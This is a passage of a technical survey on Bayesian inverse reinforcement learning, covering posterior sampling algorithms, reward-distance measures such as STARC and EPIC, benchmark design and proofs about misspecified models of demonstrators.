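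The likelihood comes from Boltzmann rationality. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise its reward, is not exploring, and follows a policy that does not change over time. Given the reward, each action is then independent evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the posterior

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Π₍ₛ,ₐ₎ exp(β Q\*(s, a; R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b; R)),

where the product covers every state and action in the demonstrations D. Ramachandran and Amir's own formula absorbs the denominator into a constant, although it depends on R. As printed, their likelihood therefore favours rewards that are high everywhere. Later papers keep the denominator.

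The posterior has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk:

1. Choose a random reward vector R on a grid of possible vectors and compute an optimal policy π for it.
2. Choose a neighbouring vector R′ at random and work out the value of every action under R′, assuming that the agent follows π afterwards.
3. If some action now beats the one that π chooses, π is no longer optimal. Starting from π, compute a new optimal policy.
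4. Move to R′ with probability min{1, P(R′ | D)/P(R | D)}, and otherwise stay at R.
5. Return to step 2. After many rounds, the vectors visited are samples from the posterior.

Step 4 uses only a ratio, so the constant that makes the posterior sum to 1 cancels. But the likelihood contains Q\*, the action values under optimal behaviour, which depend on the whole reward function, so each proposed reward creates a new planning problem. PolicyWalk reduces the work by reusing the old policy where it can, but it may still have to plan thousands of times.

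### Sampling values instead of rewards

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this planning by reversing the calculation. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes a set of optimal action values and computes the reward that would produce them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ max_b Q(s′, b) ].

At the start of the gridworld, moving up has a value of 0.656 and leads to a cell whose best action is worth 0.729. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward at the start is therefore 0.656 − 0.9 × 0.729 ≈ 0. ValueWalk evaluates the prior at this computed reward and the likelihood at the proposed values, with a correction for the change of variables. The calculation is also smooth enough to differentiate, and the gradients let the sampler take long steps without most being rejected.

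Bajgar and colleagues compared the time, in seconds, that each algorithm needs to produce the equivalent of one independent sample.

| Algorithm | Grid of 9 states | Grid of 36 states | Grid of 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, much of the gain comes from using gradients and the rest from avoiding planning. ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. On three simulated control tasks it took 2 to 19 hours, while AVRIL, a variational method from 2021, took 1 to 5 minutes.

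Variational methods replace sampling with optimisation. They take a convenient family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and adjust its parameters to approximate the posterior. AVRIL does this for the reward but keeps only a single estimate of the action values, which makes its posterior too narrow. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a distribution over the action values and derives the reward's distribution from it. The paper tests this method, QVIRL, on 100 random gridworlds with simulated Boltzmann demonstrators. Intervals meant to contain the true reward 90 per cent of the time did so 90 per cent of the time for QVIRL, 89 per cent for ValueWalk and 52 per cent for AVRIL.

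*Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) removes Q\* from the likelihood. The method first simulates agents with known rewards, then uses the actions of agents with similar rewards to estimate how probable the demonstrator's actions are under a new reward. Planning is therefore done in advance, when the agents are simulated. The behavioural assumption also enters at that stage, because the simulated agents act optimally for their rewards.

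### Earlier algorithms as posterior peaks

The Bayesian formula also makes the older algorithms easier to compare. In 2011, Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that several of them return the peak of a posterior, known as the maximum-a-posteriori or MAP estimate. They generalise the likelihood to

P(D | R) ∝ exp(β f(D; R)),

where f is a score for how well the reward R fits the demonstrations. Each algorithm corresponds to a choice of score and prior.

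| Algorithm | Score for a reward R | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories | The demonstrator's estimated value minus the optimal value | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | The same shortfall in value, or its square, as a penalty | Gaussian |
| MWAL | The optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator on the feature where that lead is smallest | Uniform |
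| Policy matching | Minus the squared gap between observed action frequencies and a smoothed optimal policy | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy IRL | The log-probability of the demonstrations under the maximum entropy distribution | Uniform |

Policy matching is a 2007 method by Neu and Szepesvári that looks for the reward whose policy best reproduces the demonstrator's choices.

The prior should represent beliefs about which rewards are plausible, and the score should represent beliefs about how the demonstrator behaves. Maximum margin planning's preference for small weights corresponds to a Gaussian prior. Ramachandran and Amir had already shown that the penalty on the absolute size of rewards in Ng and Russell's method for a fully known optimal policy corresponds to a Laplacian prior. Changing either prior does not correct a false belief about the demonstrator.

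The scores weight mistakes differently. Ng and Russell's score weights a mistake by the reward it loses, so a mistake that loses little reward hardly matters. Policy matching compares action frequencies, so if its smoothed policy is close to optimal, a mistake that loses little reward counts about as much as one that loses a lot. Every score still compares the demonstrator with behaviour that is optimal or nearly optimal for the candidate reward, so a habit still looks like a preference.

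### When the mean and the peak disagree

A learner with a posterior over rewards has to choose a policy, usually by planning for either the mean reward or the reward at the posterior's peak. Choi and Kim show that these two choices can conflict, using an example with five states in a row, s₁ to s₅. Action a₁ moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, while a₂ always leads to s₁. The discount factor is 0.9 and the true rewards are 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so a₁ is optimal everywhere. The learner observes a₁ chosen in every state and is given that the three middle rewards are zero. It has to infer the two end rewards, R₁ and R₅, given that both lie between 0 and 1.

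If a move off either end leaves the agent where it is, always taking a₁ gives

V(s₁) = 2.74 R₁ + 1.87 R₅ and V(s₂) = 1.40 R₁ + 2.22 R₅.

In s₁, a₂ keeps the agent in place and a₁ may move it to s₂, so a₁ is better exactly when s₂ is worth more than s₁. This requires R₁ to be less than 0.258 R₅. The other states impose weaker conditions, and the true ratio R₁/R₅ = 0.1 satisfies them all.

A higher R₅ or a lower R₁ makes each observation of a₁ more probable. With a uniform prior, the posterior therefore peaks at R₁ = 0 and R₅ = 1. With Choi and Kim's Gaussian priors, which have a variance of 1 and are centred on the true rewards, it peaks at R₅ = 1 and a value of R₁ between 0 and 0.1. With either prior, planning with the rewards at the peak gives a₁ in every state.

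The posterior mean behaves differently because the true rewards lie close to a corner of the permitted range. Most other rewards in that range have a higher R₁, a lower R₅ or both. Restricting the Gaussian priors to the range from 0 to 1 moves their mean from (0.1, 1) to (0.47, 0.54), and the demonstrations move it only part of the way back. Choi and Kim found that the optimal policy for the posterior mean takes a₂ in s₁ and a₁ elsewhere, which implies a ratio of R₁ to R₅ between 0.26 and 0.32. An agent that starts in s₁ and follows this policy never leaves. It earns 1.00 under the true rewards, compared with 2.14 for always taking a₁. With a uniform prior, the optimal policy for the posterior mean also takes the wrong action in s₂.

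Ramachandran and Amir proved that planning for the posterior mean reward minimises the expected loss under the posterior. This holds because a policy's value is linear in the rewards, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. They also argue for the mean on the grounds that a posterior often has several peaks, none of them representative.

The theorem and the example are compatible, because the theorem concerns an average over possible rewards, while the example has one true reward. Choi and Kim object that the mean gives weight to rewards under which the observed actions were mistakes. But a Boltzmann demonstrator does make mistakes, so a learner that assumes such a demonstrator has no reason to exclude those rewards. The case for the peak is mainly empirical. In a simulated car race, a driver who liked speed reached the goal in 20.4 steps on average.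 The policy planned for the peak took 24.8 steps and the one planned for the mean took 33.0, because the mean overvalued speed slightly more. Both estimates worked with a slow driver. The peak also did better in Choi and Kim's gridworlds.

### Confidence in a wrong model

Unlike a single estimate, a posterior can show the different rewards that could explain the demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues ran ValueWalk on a nine-cell grid in which the demonstrator heads for a final cell worth 10. The posterior included mildly negative rewards for that cell, but only when other cells were also negative, because the demonstrator might have been escaping from them.

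All of these probabilities assume that the likelihood is correct. Suppose that someone in the gridworld dislikes mud, with a true weight of −0.5, and on half of their walks chooses the first step as a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 10 would. On the other half, they step into the mud out of habit. Overall, they take the muddy first step 52 per cent of the time. A learner that is given the goal's weight of 1 and assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 can match this frequency only by putting the mud's weight near −0.16.

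With a flat prior, 100 first steps give a 95 per cent interval of about −0.20 to −0.12. With 10,000, the interval shrinks to within about 0.004 of −0.16. The true weight lies outside both intervals, and further outside the second relative to its width. Each new observation counts as independent evidence about the reward, so more data concentrates the posterior around the wrong weight. Computing the posterior more accurately does not help. The good coverage of QVIRL and ValueWalk in the random gridworlds depended on demonstrators who followed the assumed model.

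A Bayesian learner can be uncertain about how the demonstrator behaves if its prior includes other behavioural models, such as one with habits or one with an unknown β. The posterior then covers both behavioural models and rewards, but any model left out of the prior still has zero probability.

### Rewards from classification and regression

Checking how well a maximum entropy model fits the data does not reveal the problem either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is exactly what a maximum causal entropy demonstrator would do under some reward. One such reward is r(s, a) = log π(a | s). If a walker at the start moves up 95 per cent of the time and right 5 per cent, rewards of −0.05 and −3.00 for those actions, with rewards calculated the same way in the other cells,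 reproduce the behaviour without reference to mud or goals.

The paper turns this observation into an algorithm called GenPQR. Since potential shaping connects this reward to the other rewards that fit, the learner only has to choose among them. It does so by fixing the average reward in each state, Σₐ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s), with weights μ and a target g that it takes from outside knowledge. The economists' anchor action is the special case in which μ puts all its weight on one action. The algorithm then has three steps:

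1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's actions, which gives an estimate of log π(a | s).
2. Use repeated regressions to find the function Q that satisfies Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ E[ Σ_b μ(b | s′) Q(s′, b) ].
3. Return r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b μ(b | s) Q(s, b) + g(s).

Step 2 evaluates a fixed policy μ, so the learner never has to search for an optimal one. The simulations compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, a 2020 method that relies on observations of the anchor action. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor, the mean squared error in the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor, the errors were closer, at 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR.

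The paper separates two kinds of misspecification. Behavioural misspecification means that the demonstrator does not choose actions the way the method assumes. Statistical misspecification means that the classifier or regression cannot represent the function it must learn. GenPQR's error bound adds the error in Q to a multiple of the error in log π. When the data cover the relevant states and actions perfectly and γ = 0.9, that multiple is 10, so small errors in predicting the demonstrator's actions can become large errors in the reward.

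More data and more flexible models can reduce both terms. But the bound limits the distance to the reward that the maximum entropy model implies, which may differ from the demonstrator's own reward under behavioural misspecification. For the walker with the muddy habit, if the classifier learned the 52 per cent exactly and the regression were perfect, the bound would be zero, but the recovered reward would still represent the habit as a preference.

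## How comparisons are built and scored

Ziebart and colleagues judged their method by how much of a taxi's route it predicted. Choi and Kim counted the steps a simulated race car took to reach its goal, and the GenPQR simulations measured the squared error in the reward. A method can do well on one of these scores and badly on another, so any claim that one method is more robust than another depends on what the researchers measured.

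### Weight distance and value loss

When the true reward is linear in known features, the simplest score is the Euclidean distance between the true and inferred weights. Value loss instead measures how much an error in the inferred reward hurts performance. It is the value of the best possible policy minus that of a policy optimal for the inferred reward, with both values calculated under the true reward. We can compute it in the environment where the demonstrator acted or in one with different dynamics.

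The gridworld illustrates how far these scores can diverge. Its true weights are 1 for the goal and −0.5 for mud. Blocking the upper middle cell changes the dynamics. The last row of the table shows the maximum entropy fit to the 20 walks.

| Inferred weights (goal, mud) | Distance from true weights | Value loss, original grid | Value loss, cell blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.296 | 0 |
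| (1, −2) | 1.50 | 0 | 0.36 |
| (7.14, −3.08) | 6.66 | 0 | 0 |

The weights furthest from the true ones are roughly seven times too large, but they are the only ones that lose no reward in either grid, because their ratio is nearly right. The weights (1, −2) lose no reward in the grid with the detour but do lose some in the grid without it.

Doubling every true reward doubles the value loss, so comparisons across environments need a common scale. A common choice is to divide the loss by the difference in value between the best and worst policies. In the original grid, the worst policy moves back and forth between the start and the mud for ever and earns −2.37. The loss of 0.296 is therefore about 10 per cent of that difference.

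In a small grid, we can compute the best policy for an inferred reward exactly. In a larger environment, someone has to train a policy on that reward, and a failure in training can look like a failure of the reward. A method's own policy can also perform well when the reward it learned is poor, so its performance is weak evidence about the reward. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) ran Adversarial IRL, which trains a policy alongside the reward, in a simulated maze where an agent has to get round a wall. That policy had an average return of −5.43, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. But when they trained a new policy from scratch on the learned reward, its return was −27.3. With the wall moved, a new policy trained on the learned reward got −22.7, compared with −6.59 for one trained on the true reward. They suggest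 that the learned reward was reasonable only for the steps that the original policy took.

### STARC distance

Comparing reward functions directly avoids training a policy, but plain Euclidean distance is a bad way to do it. In the earlier example, an agent can stay or switch in each of two states, X and Y, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for every step that ends in Y. Dividing this reward by 100 gives a reward function that is only 0.028 away from its negative, yet the two rank all policies in opposite orders. Under the first, the best plan from X is to go to Y and stay there, and under the second this is the worst plan. Skalse and Abate raise this objection to a 2022 analysis of misspecification by Hong and colleagues, which measures errors by Euclidean distance.

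Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances that first remove the differences that do not affect the ranking of policies. The name stands for "standardised reward comparison". Skalse and Abate, who state their theorems about wrong behavioural models in terms of this distance, use the following version:

1. Take all the reward functions that shaping and redistribution can produce from R, and choose the one with the smallest Euclidean length. Call it c(R).
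2. Divide c(R) by its length to get s(R), which removes differences of scale. If the length is zero, leave c(R) as it is.
3. Halve the Euclidean distance between the two standardised rewards: d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖.

The result lies between 0 and 1. It is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike.

In the two-state example, the original reward is (0, 1, 1, 0) for the steps X to X, X to Y, Y to Y and Y to X, in that order. Redistribution lets us set the rewards for impossible steps, such as staying in X and arriving in Y, to zero, so we can leave them out. Potentials of about 5.25 for X and 4.75 for Y then give the shortest version, (−0.525, 0.028, 0.525, −0.028). Dividing by its length, 0.743, gives (−0.706, 0.037, 0.706, −0.037). In this form, the reward is almost entirely a penalty for staying in X and an equal bonus for staying in Y.

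The next table compares the original reward with three others. The correlation weights the four possible steps equally, the value loss is for an agent starting in X, and EPIC is an earlier distance that also runs from 0 to 1.

| Other reward | Euclidean distance | Correlation | EPIC | STARC | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped: (0, 10, 0, −10) | 13.49 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staying in Y undervalued: (0, 1, 0.4, 0) | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 4.74 |
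| Negative: (0, −1, −1, 0) | 2.83 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The second reward is the closest match to the original by both Euclidean distance and correlation. But an agent that maximizes it switches at every step, because a reward of 1 every other step is worth more than 0.4 every step. This agent earns 5.26 under the original reward instead of 10. The shaped reward is a worse match on both measures, yet an agent that maximizes it still earns 10.

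Skalse and colleagues proved that STARC distance limits the possible loss from above and below. Let J₁ and J₂ be the values of a policy under R₁ and R₂. If a learner replaces policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that R₂ rates at least as highly, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where U is a positive constant for the environment. There is also a positive constant L such that, for some pair of policies, the loss is at least L times the same product. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC to within constant factors.

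STARC is stricter than ordinary value loss because its worst case covers every pair of policies. In the gridworld, the weights (1, −2) lead to the right route, so their value loss is zero. But they rank crossing the mud below wandering, so their STARC distance from the true reward is above zero. This strictness is useful when the goal is to learn what someone wants, but largely irrelevant when the goal is to copy their behavior.

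Skalse and colleagues tested how well different distances between rewards correlate with the loss from an optimal policy, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. Replacing Euclidean lengths with sums of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873.

Finding the shortest equivalent reward is difficult in large environments. Skalse and colleagues offer a replacement for the first step that needs only samples. Pick any fixed policy, calculate its value function V under R, and use

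c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ],

where S′ is a random next state. For the policy that never switches, this formula turns (0, 1, 1, 0) into (0, 10, 0, −10), which is the shaped reward in the table. Estimates can be noisy, however. In a simulated robot arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, when the real distance was zero. The estimate for the reward's negative was 1.71. They could still rank the candidate rewards correctly, but the numbers themselves meant little.

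### EPIC and the choice of transitions

Gleave and colleagues had introduced EPIC, short for "equivalent-policy invariant comparison", in 2020. It removes shaping with the formula

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

where S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state drawn independently from fixed distributions. Raising the potential of s lowers the first term and raises −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in a similar way. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

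Gleave and colleagues left transition probabilities out of the formula because a step that is impossible in training may become possible when the environment changes. In one of their gridworlds, two rewards lead to the same optimal policy when every move succeeds but to different ones when the agent can slip. A test without slipping would not distinguish the two rewards, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

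Ignoring the dynamics also has drawbacks. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes EPIC for evaluating learned rewards on transitions outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate, and proposes a distance called DARD that uses the dynamics. Skalse and colleagues showed that neither EPIC nor DARD gives the guarantees that STARC does. For example, two rewards that share huge values on impossible transitions can have a correlation close to 1 while disagreeing about every possible transition. For tests where the dynamics change, Skalse and colleagues recommend calculating STARC with the new transition probabilities. This works if the researcher knows the new dynamics, whereas EPIC is meant for cases where they are unknown.

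EPIC also depends on which transitions the researcher samples. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the true maze reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Policies trained on it failed, with an average return of −30.4. Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when the sampled transitions came from random movement, which rarely reaches that spot, but 0.397 when they came from a mixture of random and expert movement. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards when the sample contains few of the possible transitions.

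### One table, two winners

Choi and Kim's 2011 comparison shows how much the choice of score matters. Their smallest problem is a 24 by 24 grid divided into 36 square regions, with one feature and one weight per region. Moves fail 30 per cent of the time, sending the agent in a random direction. The discount factor is 0.99. The demonstrator is optimal, and each method receives 10 trajectories of 50 steps. Results are averaged over 10 sets of demonstrations.

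| Method | Prior on the weights | Weight error | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | True | 0.85 | 10.74 |
| Maximum entropy | Uniform | 6.05 | 0.33 |
| Maximum entropy score, posterior peak | True | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Policy matching, plain gradient | Uniform | 3.77 | 0.15 |
| Policy matching, natural gradient | Uniform | 3.04 | 2.49 |
| Policy matching score, posterior peak | True | 0.48 | 0.17 |
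| Bayesian IRL, posterior mean | Uniform | 3.27 | 1.38 |
| Bayesian IRL, posterior mean | True | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| Bayesian IRL, posterior peak | Uniform | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| Bayesian IRL, posterior peak | True | 0.83 | 0.16 |

Maximum margin planning has about one-seventh the weight error of maximum entropy but more than thirty times the value loss. Choi and Kim attribute maximum margin planning's poor policies to the small amount of data.

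Part of its success on weight error comes from the prior. Choi and Kim drew the true weights from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and they count maximum margin planning among the methods that used this distribution because it penalises large weights. Three pairs of methods in the table share a score for fitting the demonstrations and differ mainly in the prior: the two maximum entropy rows, plain policy matching and its posterior peak, and the two peaks for Bayesian IRL. In each pair, the true prior cuts the weight error by a factor of five to eight but barely changes the value loss. The prior improved the policies more in the larger grids. With 64 weights on a 32 by 32 grid, it reduced the value loss of the Bayesian peak from 1.63 to 0.41.

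Setting every weight to zero gives a useful baseline. Choi and Kim give the variance of the weights as 0.1, so 36 of them have a typical length of √3.6, or about 1.9. All zeros would therefore have a weight error of about 1.9, lower than every method with a uniform prior, although zero weights contain no information about what to do. Maximum margin planning compares even worse with this baseline if 0.1 was really the standard deviation. All zeros would then have errors of about 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4 on the three 24 by 24 problems and 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 on the three 32 by 32 ones. Maximum margin planning had errors of 0.85, 1.26 and 2.38 on the first three and 0.83, 1.61 and 3.17 on the others, so its error would have been lower than the baseline's on only two of the six problems, by about 1 per cent each time.

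Maximum entropy's large weight error may be mostly due to scale. Its model assumes a certain amount of randomness in the demonstrator's choices, so it needs large weights to explain a demonstrator who never errs. A column of STARC distances would have settled this, but STARC did not yet exist.

### How recent papers test recovered rewards

Robotics papers now often report several scores. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare their method, LFIRL, with eight others. In simulated mazes and a simulated kitchen, they train a new policy on each recovered reward and count its successes. On two harder tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into place and turning a pen with a robot hand, they instead check whether the recovered reward separates good trajectories from bad ones. They also calculate the correlation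 between the recovered and true rewards on the same states and actions.

These scores conflict too. On the block task, the offline version of a maximum likelihood method has a correlation of 0.45 with the true reward but classifies only 43 per cent of trajectories correctly. Guessing would get about half right, because the good and bad sets are the same size. On the same task, DIFO scores higher than LFIRL on ordinary correlation (0.83 to 0.72) but slightly lower on rank correlation (0.79 to 0.81).

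Ranking trajectories takes little computation and needs only labels for good and bad behaviour, but the result depends on which trajectories the researcher chooses. A reward can rank clumsy attempts below skilful ones and still overvalue behaviour that appears in neither set. Optimising the reward will push a planner towards such errors, as it did with the policies trained on Mirage.

With language models, researchers can know the true reward by training the demonstrator themselves. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) took five existing reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, and treated each in turn as the true reward. They trained the 2023 language model Llama 2 to maximise the score, then inferred a reward from the difference between its answers before and after training. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The two rewards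 also agreed on 89 to 93 per cent of the highest-scoring tenth of answers, which matters because training pushes a model towards those answers.

Beigi and colleagues then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the inferred reward. A judge model preferred its answers to the demonstrator's 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean the two were indistinguishable. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, did slightly better in their comparison, at 49.6 per cent against 48.1 for the inferred reward. Reproducing the demonstrator's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the inferred reward is correct, and the direct comparison with the true reward models is stronger evidence.

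### Test environments and what they isolate

Gridworlds are the most common test environment because the researcher can plan exactly, set the true reward and introduce any fault. But they are small, and a method that works on 36 cells may be impossible to run on a robot. Driving simulators, such as Abbeel and Ng's, test whether a method can balance competing aims, but the true reward is unknown when a person drives.

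Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, built a set of small diagnostic tasks, each designed to test one ability or reveal one fault. Four of them bear directly on the assumptions of IRL:

- RiskyPath offers a safe route to a goal and a shortcut that may end in a reward of −100. Original maximum entropy IRL does badly and the causal version does well, as the theory of random outcomes predicts.
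- NoisyObs describes the agent's position with two numbers and adds 20 numbers of pure noise, so the learner has to work out which features matter.
- InitShift starts the learner in a part of the environment that the demonstrator never visited. Every method that relied on demonstrations failed, because the data contained nothing about which way to go.
- EarlyTerm lets the agent end an episode early. In one version every step earns 1, so the agent should keep going, and in the other every step costs 1, so it should stop.

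EarlyTerm exposed a fault in the code rather than in the theory. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) on it. GAIL trains a policy so that a classifier cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. Two implementations matched the expert when episodes should be long and did worse than random when they should be short. The third did the reverse. On any task where the right behaviour prolongs the episode, the first two would look better than they are.

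Freire and colleagues released their tasks in a software package called seals, which also contains modified versions of standard simulated robots. The *imitation* library (2022), a collection of imitation and IRL algorithms, uses five of these robots for benchmarking. The modified robots always include the robot's position among the observations, so that the reward can depend on it, and they prevent episodes from ending early. If a fall ended the episode, a method biased towards long episodes could learn to stay upright without inferring anything about the task.

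*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tests how imitation methods perform when conditions differ from those in the demonstrations. It uses human demonstrations of eight tasks in which a robot moves about or pushes coloured blocks. All the demonstrations for a task start from the same arrangement of objects. The tests vary one thing at a time, such as the layout, colours, number of blocks or physics, and then change everything at once.

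With 10 demonstrations per task, GAIL averaged 0.72 out of 1 in the original arrangement, 0.60 when the shapes changed, 0.27 when the colours changed and 0.22 when the layout changed. Behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the demonstrator's next action, fell from 0.64 to 0.14 when the layout changed. Toyer and colleagues found that some policies repeated the same movement wherever the blocks were.

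Those results concern policies carried over to new arrangements. Testing an inferred reward on MAGICAL would require training a new policy with that reward in each arrangement. Toyer and colleagues also tried apprenticeship learning but could not get it to work well on most tasks. Neither MAGICAL nor DERAIL varies how irrational the demonstrator is, and Freire and colleagues used optimal demonstrators throughout DERAIL.

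### Designing a fair comparison

To find out which method copes best with a false assumption, a researcher needs to know the true reward and control how far the assumption is violated. The first test should have no violation. A method that fails this test has a bug, a poor optimiser or too little data, and its failures in later tests are weak evidence about misspecification. The researcher can then increase one violation at a time to measure how quickly each method degrades.

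As an illustration, take an invented experiment on random gridworlds whose rewards depend on eight features.

| Assumption | Reference level | Mild fault | Moderate fault | Severe fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps taken out of habit | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Relevant features hidden from the learner | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Trajectories observed | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 5 |

The reference condition and the nine single faults make 10 conditions. Combining every faulty level of one assumption with every faulty level of another adds 9 conditions for each of the three pairs of assumptions, or 27 in all. With 20 random gridworlds per condition and five methods, the 37 conditions require 3,700 fits. Measuring each fit's value loss in the original grid and in one with some cells blocked gives 7,400 results.

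Testing pairs of faults matters because real demonstrations rarely have only one. Suppose a method loses 1 per cent of the possible value in the reference condition, 6 per cent with a moderate habit and 9 per cent with two hidden features. If the extra losses of 5 and 8 percentage points added up, the method would lose 14 per cent with both faults. A loss of 30 per cent would mean that each fault makes the other's effect worse, which tests of single faults cannot reveal.

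All methods should run on the same 20 gridworlds, so that an unusually hard one affects them equally. Repeated runs also matter, and their number varies between studies. Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm with 15 random seeds, Chen and colleagues with 5, and Beigi and colleagues with 3.

Equal budgets are hard to define. Chen and colleagues gave every method the same number of demonstrations and environment steps, but on their smallest maze LFIRL finished in 0.43 hours while another method took 9.76. Fixing the computing time instead of the number of steps may produce a different ranking.

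A comparison also needs to set how much tuning each method gets. Freire and colleagues did no tuning and mostly kept the default settings, which treats all methods alike but favours those with good defaults. The choice of implementation can also decide the outcome. On a parabola-tracing task, one implementation of Adversarial IRL came close to the expert and another did worse than random.

### Common confounds

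In a simulation, the program that generates the demonstrations may choose actions according to the behavioural model that one of the methods assumes. A Boltzmann demonstrator satisfies Bayesian IRL's assumption exactly but violates that of Ng and Russell's method. The language model experiment has the same problem. Beigi and colleagues trained the demonstrator to maximise a reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The ideal policy for this objective chooses each answer with probability proportional to the original model's probability times the exponential of the scaled reward, and their method inverts this formula. High correlations show that the inversion works, but a person who wrote the answers would not follow the formula. One remedy is to repeat the reference condition with an optimal, a Boltzmann and a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, so that each method has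 one test in which its model is right and others in which it is wrong.

The features given to a learner can also reveal how the true reward was built. In Choi and Kim's grids, the learner's 36 features are the same 36 regions used to build the true reward. Someone studying real behaviour has no such list and may omit relevant features or include many irrelevant ones. Adding irrelevant features, as NoisyObs does, tests only the second problem. In a fairer test, one person would set the reward and another would choose the features without seeing it.

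The true reward can also leak in through tuning. Most methods have settings such as an inverse temperature, a penalty on large weights or a number of training steps. If the researcher picks the settings with the lowest value loss, every method has used information it would lack in practice, and the method with the most settings to adjust gains the most. Supplying the true prior leaks information in the same way. The researcher can instead choose the settings that best predict unseen demonstrations, or tune them on one group of environments and report results on another. When the behavioural model is wrong, though, the reward that best predicts the next demonstration may be one that treats a habit as a preference.

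## What proofs show about a wrong model of the demonstrator

A proof can cover every fault in a model of the demonstrator, including those a researcher would not think to test in an experiment. Two groups have proved how far a wrong behavioural model can mislead a learner, and they drew nearly opposite conclusions. Skalse and Abate concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, concluded that inferred rewards should improve as models of people improve. The theorems are compatible because they concern different errors and rest on different assumptions.

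### A definition of robustness

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) treats a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The learner assumes the demonstrator follows the model f, but the demonstrator actually follows g. If the true reward is R\*, the learner observes the policy g(R\*) and returns some reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R\*). The setup assumes unlimited data, so there is no sampling error.

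In 2023 they counted R_h as correct if it had the same optimal policies as R\*, or the same ranking of all policies. That test cannot tell a small error from a large one, so in 2024 Skalse and Abate replaced it with a distance d, usually STARC. They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
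3. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
4. f and g are not the same function.

Condition 1 limits the learner's error. Condition 2 requires the same accuracy when the model is correct, which excludes cases where g happens to avoid behaviour from which f cannot infer the reward accurately enough. Condition 3 ensures that the learner never observes behaviour its model rules out. A single pair of rewards that breaks condition 1 or 2 makes f fail.

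Outside trivial environments, the optimality model violates condition 2 for every sufficiently small ε, because rewards with the same optimal policies can rank other policies differently. It is therefore not robust to any misspecification for those values of ε. Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy are each ε-robust to exactly those demonstrators who, whatever their reward, behave as the model predicts for some reward within ε of it.

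### Errors that leave the ranking intact

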